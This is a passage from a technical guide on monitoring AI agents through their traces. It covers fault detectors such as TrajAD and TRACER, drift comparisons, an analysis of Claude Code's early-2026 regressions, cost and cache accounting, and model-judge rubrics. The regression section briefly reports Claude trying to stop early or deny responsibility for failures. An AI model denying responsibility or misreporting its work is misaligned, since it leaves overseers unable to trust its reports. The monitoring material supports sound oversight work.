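| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score, averaged over the faulty and the sound runs. In the last column, an answer counts as correct only if the model names the right step and describes the error in words that roughly match the reference. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing.

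The gain in locating faults is large, and useful if the agent is to retry from the step before the error. The gain in detection is smaller, and 50% of the test runs are faulty, which is a very high share. If the table's figures are the ordinary precision and recall for faulty runs, TrajAD's false-alarm rate is about 17%. Its precision would then fall from 83% to about 20% if only 5% of runs were faulty.

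Liu and colleagues' comparison of four models shows that doubling the size of a small model helps less than training it to locate such errors. It doesn't support their conclusion that general-purpose language models can't locate these errors whatever their size, since the largest model they tested has eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies use as judges.

They also tested the detector on unfamiliar tasks by leaving the simulated physical environments out of the training data. On those tasks, macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost as high as the 83.8% with full training, but the share of faults located fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. Detection may have transferred well because a language model wrote the later part of the faulty runs, while the sound runs came unchanged from AgentBank. A detector could learn to recognise that model's writing, which would help on any task in the dataset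 but not on live traces.

An operator can reuse the method more safely than the detector itself. The same procedure works on the operator's own fault-free traces, and testing on a sample of real faults found by human reviewers would show whether the result holds outside the synthetic data.

### Uncertainty within a run

An average over a whole run can hide a single bad step. The six-transition run with a refund but no eligibility check scored 0.81. If the same rare transition occurred in a run of 60 transitions and the others averaged 0.09, the run would score 0.17. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a score that depends mainly on the worst steps.

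Their score uses the content of the messages as well as the order of calls. It has four signals:

- Surprise: the average negative log probability that the model gave to the words it wrote. This leaves out function words, numbers and very predictable words.
- Repetition: the similarity of an agent's message to its recent ones, in meaning and in wording. The two similarities are multiplied, so a list of different flights scores lower than a real loop.
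- Tool mismatch: the distance in meaning between a tool call and its result.
- User mismatch: the distance in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

The risk of a step is the largest of these signals, after each of the last three has received a weight. For the run as a whole, TRACER combines the average of the riskiest steps with the single highest risk:

run score = (1 − w) × average of the riskiest steps + w × highest step risk

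In one run of ten steps, nine steps have a risk of 0.3 and one has 2.4. In another, all ten have 0.6. The second run has the higher average risk, at 0.60 against 0.51. If the score instead gives equal weight (w = 0.5) to the mean of the two riskiest steps and to the maximum, the first run gets 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.88, and the second still gets 0.60.

Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the user. They ran three models on 50 airline, 115 retail and 114 telecom tasks, and used AUROC to measure how well TRACER separated failed runs from successful ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across the nine combinations of model and domain. The best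 of four existing uncertainty measures ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and TRACER beat it in every combination.

The evidence for taking the maximum within each step is weaker. The maximum gave a higher AUROC than the sum of the signals in all nine combinations, but the difference was 0.03 or less in eight of them. With so few tasks per domain, differences that small could be due to chance.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, TRACER crossed its alarm threshold within the first fifth of the run in 97.4% of failed telecom tasks. This figure alone doesn't show how well the alarm separates failed runs from successful ones, because an alarm that went off early in every run would reach 100%. Tayebati and colleagues give no matching figure for successful tasks, but they report an AUROC of 0.691 for this agent on telecom tasks. If the alarm uses the same scores as the AUROC, a recall of 97.4% is possible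 only if at least 29% of successful runs also set it off.

The benchmark counts a run as successful if its end state meets the requirements, so these figures provide little information about silent faults. The surprise signal requires the probabilities of the model's words, which a trace may not contain. Without them, TRACER can still run on the other three signals.

### Comparing one period or version with another

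An operator can find out whether an agent's behaviour has changed by comparing many traces from one period with many from another. Ratios are the simplest measure. For a coding agent, the number of files it reads per edit gives some idea of how much it investigates before changing anything. For the refund desk, a useful ratio is the number of eligibility checks per refund.

A ratio of totals gives long sessions the most weight, so a few very long sessions can shift it. The median of per-session ratios avoids this but may not change when a problem affects only long sessions, so it makes sense to track both.

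Comparing whole distributions shows more than comparing a single ratio. Suppose that 70% of past runs ended in a refund, 28% in an escalation and 2% in neither, and that this week's shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Half the sum of the absolute differences is (10 + 2 + 8) ÷ 2 = 10 percentage points, so one run in ten would have to end differently to restore the old distribution. The same calculation works for the share of calls that go to each tool, or for how often each tool follows a given tool. The tests behind an alert determine whether a difference is larger than normal variation.

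The harder problem is that users may have started asking for different things. In the made-up example below, a coding agent reads seven files per edit in old code and one per edit in new projects, and both rates stay constant.

| | Edits in old code | Edits in new projects | Total reads | Reads per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 900 | 100 | 6,400 | 6.4 |
| Second month | 200 | 800 | 2,200 | 2.2 |

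The overall ratio falls by two thirds although the agent behaves exactly as before. The operator can avoid this mistake by comparing the ratio separately for each type of task, or by combining the separate ratios with the same weights in both months. With the first month's weights, the second month's overall ratio is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4.

Software versions need the same separation, and a "version" has to include the model, the instructions and settings such as the amount of reasoning. The best comparison runs two versions at the same time on randomly assigned requests, so that differences in date and type of task even out. Changes in logging can also be mistaken for changes in behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that one common log format repeats a message's token count on every record belonging to that message. Adding up the records without removing duplicates inflated the input token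 count by up to 3.49 times, so an update that only splits messages into more records could appear to increase token use.

### The Claude Code regressions of early 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads, searches and edits files through tool calls. In early April 2026, a user complained on GitHub that it had become much worse at complex work. The user based this on an analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, recorded between 30 January and 1 April.

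Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed the complaint, but the logs were Ben Vanik's, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model under criticism, analysed them and wrote the text. Vanik's own copy, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published under the account name benvanik (2026), clarifies these roles. Other sources differ on who should get credit. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the GitHub account behind the complaint to Laurenzo, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits Laurenzo with the analysis. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the analysis to Vanik.

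The analysis divides the logs into periods, of which these are the first three:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Claude also replaced whole files more often instead of making small edits. Vanik attributes these changes to a reduction in thinking, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Between 5 and 12 March, Anthropic gradually hid all of this text from session logs. Vanik estimates the length of the hidden thinking from a signature attached to each block, because the signature's length had closely tracked the text's length when the text was visible. By this estimate, the median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about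 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on GitHub and Hacker News that hiding the text changed only the display, not the thinking itself, and that the text's absence from the logs had probably influenced the analysis. But Cherny also named two changes that would have affected how much the model thought. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think. On 3 March, the default effort dropped to medium, which Cherny called a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users, though users could raise it again.

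The complaints continued. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports speculation that Anthropic had weakened the model to save computing power, which the company denied. Fortune (2026) reports that some users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced complaints about Claude Code's quality to three changes in the product. The company said the API, through which other software uses its models, was unaffected.

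| Change | In effect | Overlap with Vanik's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Last four weeks |
| After an hour's idle time, a bug removed earlier thinking on every later turn instead of once | 26 March to 10 April | Last seven days |
| New instruction limited the length of the agent's text | 16 to 20 April | None |

Anthropic had begun to investigate in early March, but at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. The idle-session bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality from the length limit. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only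 when Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

### What caused the fall in reads per edit

The postmortem confirms that Claude Code had got worse for some users. InfoQ notes that it doesn't verify every claim in the analysis, but finds that the symptoms closely match the three causes. The dates are a problem for this view. Between the first period and 8 to 23 March, reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and only the change in default effort took effect early enough to contribute. The weekly figures show that even this change came late:

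| Week starting | Reads per edit | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Logs begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort; thinking text starts to disappear from logs |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Idle-session bug |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Logs end on 1 April |

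About three quarters of the ratio's fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had happened by late February. Hiding the thinking text can't explain that early drop either, because all of the text was still visible until 4 March. The timing fits the switch to Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking much better. Cherny's date for the switch is ten days into the fourteen-day baseline, so the analysis may largely compare two models that behave differently. Anthropic's postmortem lists no change from before 4 March as a cause.

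The rest of the fall, from about 3 to about 2, coincided with the lower default effort. But in early March Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time to running between five and more than ten, spread over ten projects. In February the work had concentrated on two parts of one compiler project. New projects may need fewer reads per edit, as in the made-up example above, and the analysis doesn't give ratios by project, which could rule this out. Helper agents started by other agents also complicate the count, and they made 26% of the model requests in March. If one agent reads a file and another edits it, a count within each session would record an edit without a prior read.

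The scale-up came after the mid-February drop, so it can't explain it. But it makes the March figures hard to interpret, and it affects the part of the fall that the change in effort might explain.

The baseline is also small. Its 72 edits without a prior read make up 6.2% of its edits, which implies about 1,160 edits in total. The same calculation gives about 14,900 for 8 to 23 March. With this many edits, chance would be an unlikely explanation if they were independent, but edits in one session resemble each other, and a few large tasks could have shaped the baseline. The ratio was 21.8 in the first, incomplete week, which suggests how much it can vary with the work.

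Other figures in the analysis are less reliable. It reports an eightyfold rise in model requests, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, but most of February's requests must be missing from the count, because Vanik sent 5,608 prompts that month and each prompt needs at least one request. The analysis also counts 173 cases in March in which a script flagged Claude for trying to stop early or deny responsibility for a failure, and none before 8 March. Vanik apparently wrote the script only after the trouble had started, which would explain why there are no earlier cases. The total of 173 also doesn't match the analysis's own breakdowns, which add up to 149 by category and 176 by day.

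Vanik may still have been right about the quality of the work. Interruptions rose more than sixfold between the first period and 8 to 23 March, and the report describes Claude inserting new code in the middle of existing comments because it had not read the file. A user who has lost trust will also watch more closely and interrupt sooner, but the complaints are consistent with Anthropic's own finding that medium effort slightly reduced intelligence. The logs are good evidence that Claude Code's behaviour changed for this user, but much weaker evidence for any one cause.

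The same logs allowed a better test. Anthropic hid the thinking text in stages, and on 8 March it was missing from 58% of the blocks. Comparing sessions with and without visible thinking on the same days and in the same projects would have shown whether hiding it was associated with fewer reads. Giving the agent the same tasks at high and medium effort could have tested the change in effort.

Anthropic had far more data than Vanik, but an average over all users can hide a serious problem in a small group. If a bug affects only sessions resumed after an hour's idle time, and these make up 5% of all sessions, a 40% drop in their reads per edit lowers the overall average by only 2%, assuming the sessions were otherwise alike. A separate average for the resumed sessions would show the full 40% drop. Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions,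 and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence. During a gradual rollout, the old and new versions run at the same time, so the company can compare their traces from the same days and types of task.

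## Latency and cost per task

An agent can take the right actions and still be too slow or too expensive. Checks on time and cost need only a trace's timings and token counts, so they are cheap to run and work even where privacy rules keep content out of the trace.

Much of the public data comes from coding agents. For *TraceLab* (2026), Zhu, Jacob and colleagues at the University of Washington recorded their own daily use of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Between September 2025 and June 2026, they collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers, containing about 357,000 steps and 433,000 tool calls. The developers used the agents for research on computer systems, so agents in other fields may behave differently.

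### Model time, tool time and human waiting

A request begins with the user's message and ends with the agent's final answer, so each request leaves one trace. Most of a request's duration is model time and tool time. The user reads, thinks and types between requests. In TraceLab, the time between requests made up 92.3% of total session time, because people left sessions open for hours or days. Session length is therefore almost useless as a measure of the agent's speed.

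Without the waiting, the times per request were as follows:

| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 4.3 min | 38.3 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min |
| Model time | 1.7 min | 28.8 s | 3.7 min | 13.6 min |
| Tool time | 2.5 min | 0.3 s | 2.3 min | 34.4 min |

A typical request spends nearly all its time on the model, but tools took 59.8% of the response time across all requests because a few tool calls are extremely slow. Calls longer than one minute were 4% of all tool calls and took 85% of total tool time. The mean tool time per request is higher than the 90th percentile, so more than nine in ten requests spend less time on tools than the mean.

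The median times for the parts of a request don't add up to the median total. The median model time and the median tool time sum to 29.1 seconds, but the median request takes 38.3 seconds. To find out why some requests are slow, an operator should pick out the slow ones before splitting their time into model and tools.

The split of time also depends on the agent. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. In sessions with several requests, the median shares of time were 80.1% for user idle time, 13.7% for the model and 2.0% for tools. In a document-extraction agent described in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), local tools took between 7% and 14% of the time, depending on the model. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering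 agent in production whose web searches took 52% of session time on average.

Some tools run in parallel with each other or with the model, so adding up the spans can give more time than the user waited. The span for the whole run avoids this problem. Tool time can also include time spent waiting for a person. For 253,000 Codex tool calls, Zhu and colleagues could compare the time from call to result with the time the tool was running. The calls took 418 hours in total, of which about 78 hours fell outside execution. Zhu and colleagues suspect that part of this was spent waiting for someone to approve a command. Recording approvals as separate spans keeps that wait out of the tool time.

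### The cost of a step

Providers charge for tokens in three main categories. Cached input is context that the model has already read in an earlier step and whose computation the provider has kept in a prefix cache. It costs about a tenth as much as fresh input, which the model has to process from scratch. Output, including reasoning, has the highest price per token. The cost of a request is a sum over its steps:

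cost = Σ (cached input × cached price + fresh input × fresh price + output × output price)

A typical step in TraceLab had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 fresh tokens and 214 output tokens. The next table prices this step at the paper's rates for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. Fresh tokens cost $6.25 per million, which is $5.00 plus a $1.25 surcharge for writing them to the cache. The last two columns show the same step after a complete cache miss, when the provider no longer has any of the earlier computation.

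| | Price per million | Tokens | Cost in cents | Tokens after a miss | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.50 | 119,000 | 5.950 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh input | $6.25 | 875 | 0.547 | 119,875 | 74.922 |
| Output | $25.00 | 214 | 0.535 | 214 | 0.535 |
| Total | | | 7.032 | | 75.457 |

The cache miss makes the step almost eleven times as expensive, although the agent does the same thing. At the paper's prices for GPT-5.5, which include no surcharge for cache writes, the cost rises from 7.0 to 60.6 cents. The token counts are medians of three separate distributions, so an actual step may not have this combination of counts, but the 7.0 cents agrees with the median cost per step of $0.07 that Zhu and colleagues calculated.

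Most of the cost of this step comes from rereading old context. The same was true across the whole dataset, where cached input made up 59.5% of spending, fresh input 29.2% and output 11.2%. The cached share tends to grow with context length. In the two sets of traces in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), it rose from 13% to 53% of the cost in one set and from 30% to 73% in the other.

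Long runs are therefore disproportionately expensive. If the context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,700 per step, close to the average growth in TraceLab, the model processes about 3.1 million input tokens over 50 steps and 10.4 million over 100. Doubling the number of steps thus more than triples the input.

The formula leaves out the cost of tools. This cost is small for many agents, but Chang and colleagues estimated that rented computing environments made up over 99% of the cost per request in one automated research application. The operator pays for these environments even while they wait for the model. An operator who tracked only tokens would miss nearly all of such an agent's cost.

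### Prefix-cache misses

In TraceLab, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. A larger version of the dataset on SyFI's *TraceLab* website, with 8,058 sessions up to July 2026, has almost the same rate. Tokens that miss the cache are so much more expensive that small changes in the hit rate matter. At the Opus prices above, a fall from 95.7% to 91.4% would raise the cost of input by a third. Such a change is easier to notice in the share of tokens that miss the cache, which doubles in this example from 4.3% to 8.6%.

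Most cache misses happen because the user takes a break. Providers delete cached computation after a while to free up memory. In TraceLab, misses began after pauses of about five minutes, and after pauses of an hour almost every step missed. Liu, Qiu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Copilot, where the median hit rate was at least 95% after pauses of up to two minutes, about 70% after two to ten minutes, and close to zero after longer ones.

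In TraceLab, only 19% of the tokens counted as fresh were new. The rest were mainly context that the model had already read and had to process again. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping the cache during users' pauses would have saved at most 12.8% of the total cost. Chang and colleagues studied a production coding agent whose cache expired after five minutes, and attributed 31.5% of its cost to expired caches. Preventing the expirations would have saved less than that, because cached tokens also cost money.

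A cache also becomes useless when the agent switches to another model, since one model can't use another's stored computation. In Copilot, the average hit rate right after a switch was 8%. The third common cause is a change to the earlier context, which, according to *Context Has a Price* (2026), invalidates the cache from that point on. Even a timestamp near the start that updates at every step would make the provider charge the fresh price for nearly everything after it. The bug in Claude Code that kept removing earlier thinking also changed old context.

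An operator can separate these causes by calculating one cache hit rate for steps that follow a user's message and another for steps that follow a tool result. In TraceLab, these rates were 84.4% and 97.5%. A fall in the first may only mean that users are taking longer breaks, but a fall in the second deserves attention because most tools return within seconds and the cache should still be there.

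### Counting every token once

An operator has to check that the token counts are right before trusting any of these figures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found one source of error in a common log format, which repeats the token count of a single model call across several records. For example, a response with reasoning, a sentence for the user and two tool calls produces four records, each listing the same input of 119,875 tokens. A program that adds them up counts 479,500 input tokens for one call.

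The 3.49-fold inflation was in a single session. Across the whole collection it was at least about twofold, and the calculated cost rose by about the same factor. Counting each response once, using the message identifier that its records share, corrects this.

The faulty count can also hide a real saving. An agent that starts making several tool calls in one step, instead of spreading them over several steps, usually uses fewer tokens because the model reads the context fewer times. But each response then has more records, so the faulty count would hardly fall, or might rise.

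Providers also define their token fields differently. Zhu and colleagues had to add three fields to get the total input for Claude, whereas the total for Codex already includes cached tokens. Adding the cached tokens again would nearly double the Codex count, and using only Claude's field for uncached input would leave out almost all of its input. Reasoning tokens are already part of the output count for both. Comparing one day's calculated cost with the provider's bill should reveal most of these errors.

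### Why averages mislead

The costs in TraceLab are even more uneven than the times:

| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | $9.70 | $0.61 | $13.40 | $178 |
| Per request | $1.01 | $0.33 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Per step | $0.11 | $0.07 | $0.20 | $0.72 |

The average session costs sixteen times as much as the median one. The most expensive 1% of sessions cost at least $178 each, so they account for at least 18% of all spending.

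With costs like these, a problem that affects most users may barely change the mean. If every session in the cheaper half cost twice as much, the mean would rise by at most $0.31, or about 3%. One expensive session can also cause a false alarm. On a day with 100 sessions, one more at $178 would raise the mean from $9.70 to $11.37, even if nothing else had changed.

The median is worth tracking for the typical user, the 90th and 99th percentiles for expensive cases, and the total for the budget. High percentiles need a lot of data. With 100 sessions a day, the 99th percentile depends on one or two sessions, so it is better to calculate it over several weeks.

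Percentiles still mix different kinds of work. When Chang and colleagues ran Claude Code on six categories of requests, the model took up to 90% of the time in some categories and tools took up to 84% in others. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) found that token use can vary greatly between programming languages, even for problems of equal difficulty. In unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile. Costs therefore need to be separated by type of task, as reads per edit are, with a separate baseline for each language.

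Human estimates of difficulty are a poor way to group tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 500 programming problems, with four runs per problem. Experts' ratings of how long each problem would take a developer correlated only weakly with token use. On the same problem, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases token use differed thirtyfold. A single request that costs twice the usual amount is therefore no reason to suspect a fault, but a doubling of the median cost for a whole type of task would be.

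### Common causes and how they look in a trace

Different problems can raise the cost of a request by similar amounts. A nine-step request like the one above costs about $0.63. If one step misses the cache completely, the cost rises to $1.32. If the agent gets stuck and needs eighteen steps, the cost rises to about $1.27, or slightly more because the context keeps growing. The trace makes it easy to tell these cases apart, while the total cost is of little help.

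| Cause | What changes in the trace | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | More steps, with failed tool calls followed by further attempts | The same error type appears several times |
| Loop | More steps without errors, with the same calls again and again | The repeated calls return the same results |
| Growing context | Cached input rises from step to step and model calls get slower | Cost per step rises within each trace |
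| Cache miss | One step has a very large fresh input and little cached input | A long pause, a model switch or a change to old context came just before |
| Slow tool | Long tool spans, with normal steps and tokens | The tool is slow in other traces at the same time |
| Overloaded model service | A longer wait for output, with normal steps and tokens | Other agents on the same service slow down too |
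| Changed model or effort setting | Output per step or steps per request shifts on a certain date | The shift appears across task types and matches a change of version |

Retries can be very expensive because every attempt adds its error message to the context. In Copilot, 9% of requests contained long retry sequences. These requests had a median of 36 model calls, compared with 9 for the most common type of request, in which the agent mainly reads code.

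Loops are harder to recognise because every call succeeds. Bai and colleagues found that agents viewed and edited the same files much more often in the most expensive runs on a problem than in the cheaper ones. But some repetition is not a loop, such as when Codex calls a tool to check whether a long command has finished. That tool accounted for about a fifth of Codex's calls in TraceLab. A check for loops should leave out such calls or set a higher limit for them.

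A growing context also slows the agent's responses. For Codex, the estimated wait before the first output rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 seconds as the input grew from 12,000 to 185,000 tokens. Many agents replace the context with a summary when it nears the model's limit, a step called compaction. This makes later steps cheaper, but Chang and colleagues found that writing the summary took 156 seconds on average. A single long delay followed by a sharp fall in input tokens is usually a compaction and doesn't need fixing.

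*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an overloaded model service can appear in an operator's records as agent failure, for instance when requests time out. The document-extraction traces in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* record each model call as one span, so they cannot separate time spent waiting in a queue from time spent writing the answer. Recording when the first token arrives helps, because a long queue delays that token but does not change the writing speed after it.

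Token counts can shift after a change of model for several reasons. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains over five weeks, during which a new model came out. Weeks in which an engineer used only the new model had 45% more tokens than weeks without it, at the same number of code changes. The model may not be the cause, since engineers may have chosen it for harder work. Differences in caching can also explain part of a shift. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mostly kept its own output in the cache for the next step, while GPT-5.5 mostly received it again as fresh input. An operator who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would therefore see more fresh input even if the agent behaved identically.

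A reduction in the effort setting, like the one in Claude Code, should mainly lower the output token count, because the model writes less reasoning. If the model then makes more mistakes and needs more steps to correct them, the cost per step may fall while the cost per request rises.

### Cost per completed task

A run may take less time and money because the agent did the task worse, so a fault can look like an improvement on a chart of time and cost. In the refund example, an agent that skipped the eligibility check would take five steps instead of six and finish in 7.9 seconds instead of 9.4. An agent that sent a holding message and stopped would finish even sooner.

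Attempts to save tokens can also raise the cost of a task. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, ran Claude Code on the same tasks with and without programs that shorten tool results before the model reads them. The most aggressive program removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool results made up only about 3% of the cost, and the agent often took extra steps to look for what was missing. Some commands also counted lines in the shortened search results and gave wrong answers without any error message. In a separate test on 29 programming tasks, the model solved five with the full text and two with the shortened text, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

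*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) reports that each time old context was deleted, the provider again charged the uncached price for everything after the first changed token. Runs also became longer when the deleted context was tool results.

A better measure than cost per run is the cost per completed task:

cost per completed task = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

The total cost has to include failed runs. *CarryOn* (2026) points out that an average over successful runs alone leaves out the cost of failures. Failures are often expensive. In Bai and colleagues' tests, models generally used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve than on problems that all of them solved, apparently because they didn't recognise when to give up.

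An operator has to estimate the success rate of live traffic from a random sample. Suppose that requests cost $1.01 on average and reviewers find 80 successes among 100 sampled requests. The estimated cost per completed task is then $1.01 ÷ 0.8 = $1.26. With a sample of this size, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, which puts the cost between $1.16 and $1.42. That range is too wide to detect a 5% saving. Reviewers who look only at the final state will also count silent faults as successes, so the sampled traces need the same process checks as any others.

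An agent with a lower cost per completed task can still be more expensive overall once the cost of handling failures is included. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 healthcare tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 tasks for $136 ($3.58 per completed task) and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $354 ($8.23 per completed task). Opus cost $218 more and failed five fewer tasks, so it is cheaper overall if each failure costs more than about $44, for example because an employee has to redo the work. The five-task difference is uncertain, however, because the benchmark has only 75 tasks.

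Accounting for reliability can change the ranking again. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. By cost per task solved in all 20 attempts, GPT-6 Astra came second and GPT-5.6-sol third. The second measure matters more to a company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended than to a developer who reads every result and can try again.

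Agarwal and colleagues advise against dividing cost by something easy to count, such as code changes, which companies sometimes do to avoid the work of judging success. Among weeks with similar numbers of code changes, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. When an engineer made twice as many changes as usual in a week, token use rose by about a fifth, so the cost per change fell by around 40% whether or not the agent had become more efficient. Engineers also used agents for analysis, research and planning, which may never lead to a code change.

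## How a model judge scores a trace

To calculate the cost per completed task, an operator has to know which tasks the agent completed, but people can read only a small share of the traces. A model judge can read far more, and it can also assess things that code handles badly, such as whether the tool results support the wording of a reply.

A judgement is an ordinary call to a language model. Software puts part of a trace into a prompt, adds a rubric (the criteria and instructions for the judge), and then converts the model's answer into a score.

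### Choosing the unit

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers model judges in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Each judge there works on a single tool call, a trace or a whole session. AWS's *Create evaluator* lists what the judge reads in each case:

| Unit | What the judge reads | Judgements for the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The available tools, everything before the call, and the call itself | 6 |
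| Trace | Earlier requests in the session, the current request with its tool calls, and the reply | 1 |
| Session | The available tools and all requests, tool calls and replies | 1, which also covers any later requests |

Judging each tool call shows exactly where a run went wrong, but it costs more because the judge rereads the run so far for each call. Over six calls, it reads about five times as much text as it would to judge the finished run once. The judge also scores only the calls that the agent made, so if the agent skips the eligibility check, the fault can show up only in the score of a later call, such as the refund.

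A trace judge can compare the reply with all the tool results before it. A session judge makes sense when success depends on several requests, for example when a customer writes again because the promised refund never arrived. But it has to wait until the session ends, and some sessions last for weeks.

### Assembling the input

The judge usually needs the agent's instructions as well as its actions. In Microsoft's Foundry, the task adherence judge compares the agent's behaviour with the rules in the agent's system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The system message is an optional input, though, and without it the judge can only guess at the rules.

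Foundry also lets the operator choose between a version of the agent's output that contains only the reply text and one that includes the tool calls and their results. Since the input accepts both plain text and full conversations, an operator who picks the text-only version by mistake may get a normal-looking score from a judge that never received the tool calls.

Microsoft's judges of tool inputs and tool results have limited support for web search, the code interpreter and several other tools, so Microsoft advises against using these judges on conversations that include any of those tools.

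### A rubric for the refund desk

AWS recommends starting the prompt with the judge's role, so that the model doesn't confuse judging a task with doing it. It also recommends breaking complex requirements into simple steps, adding one to three examples of human judgements, and starting with a two-point scale when in doubt. The rubric below follows this advice but omits the examples to save space. It also omits checks of the refund amount and the customer's identity, because code can do those.

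```
You are reviewing a finished run of a customer-support agent.
Do not answer the customer.

For each question, the judge should list the steps it relied on, give a short reason, and then answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". It should answer "unclear" only if the trace lacks the information it needs.

policy    Did the agent read the refund policy for the ordered
          item before it paid a refund or escalated?
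action    Does the final action (refund or escalation) agree
          with the result of the eligibility check?
reply     Do the tool results support every statement in the
          agent's reply?
request   Did the agent deal with everything the customer asked
          for? A justified escalation counts as dealing with a
          refund request.
```

Suppose the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. It then checks eligibility, refunds EUR 108.00 and tells the customer that a courier will collect the lamp tomorrow. Mohammadi's eight rules would pass this run, because it combines the two faults they can't detect. A good judge would return something like this:

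```
{
  "policy":  {"steps": [2, 3],
              "reason": "Step 3 repeats the order lookup.
                         No step reads the policy.",
              "answer": "no"},
  "action":  {"steps": [4, 5],
              "reason": "The check authorised EUR 108.00 and
                         the agent refunded EUR 108.00.",
              "answer": "yes"},
  "reply":   {"steps": [5, 6],
              "reason": "Step 5 confirms the refund. No tool
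                         result mentions a courier.",
              "answer": "no"},
  "request": {"steps": [5, 6],
              "reason": "The customer asked for a refund and
                         received it.",
              "answer": "yes"}
}
```

The judge writes its reason before its answer because a language model generates text in order, so a reason written afterwards couldn't influence the answer. AgentCore enforces this order by adding an instruction to the end of every custom rubric to give a reason and then a score.

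Code can then work out the overall verdict. A run fails if any answer is "no", passes if all four are "yes", and is otherwise inconclusive. A sample rubric from AWS has the same three outcomes, but the judge combines the answers itself. Inconclusive runs need a separate count, because a sudden rise probably means the traces have stopped recording something.

Separate yes-or-no answers are also easier to interpret than a single grade. Another of AWS's sample rubrics has five levels, from 0 for "Very Poor" to 1 for "Very Good". An average of 0.75 on this scale could mean that every run was good, or that three quarters were very good and the rest very poor. With the refund rubric, if the `policy` answers got worse one day while the other three stayed the same, the operator would see that.

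### Rejecting unreadable answers and storing the rest

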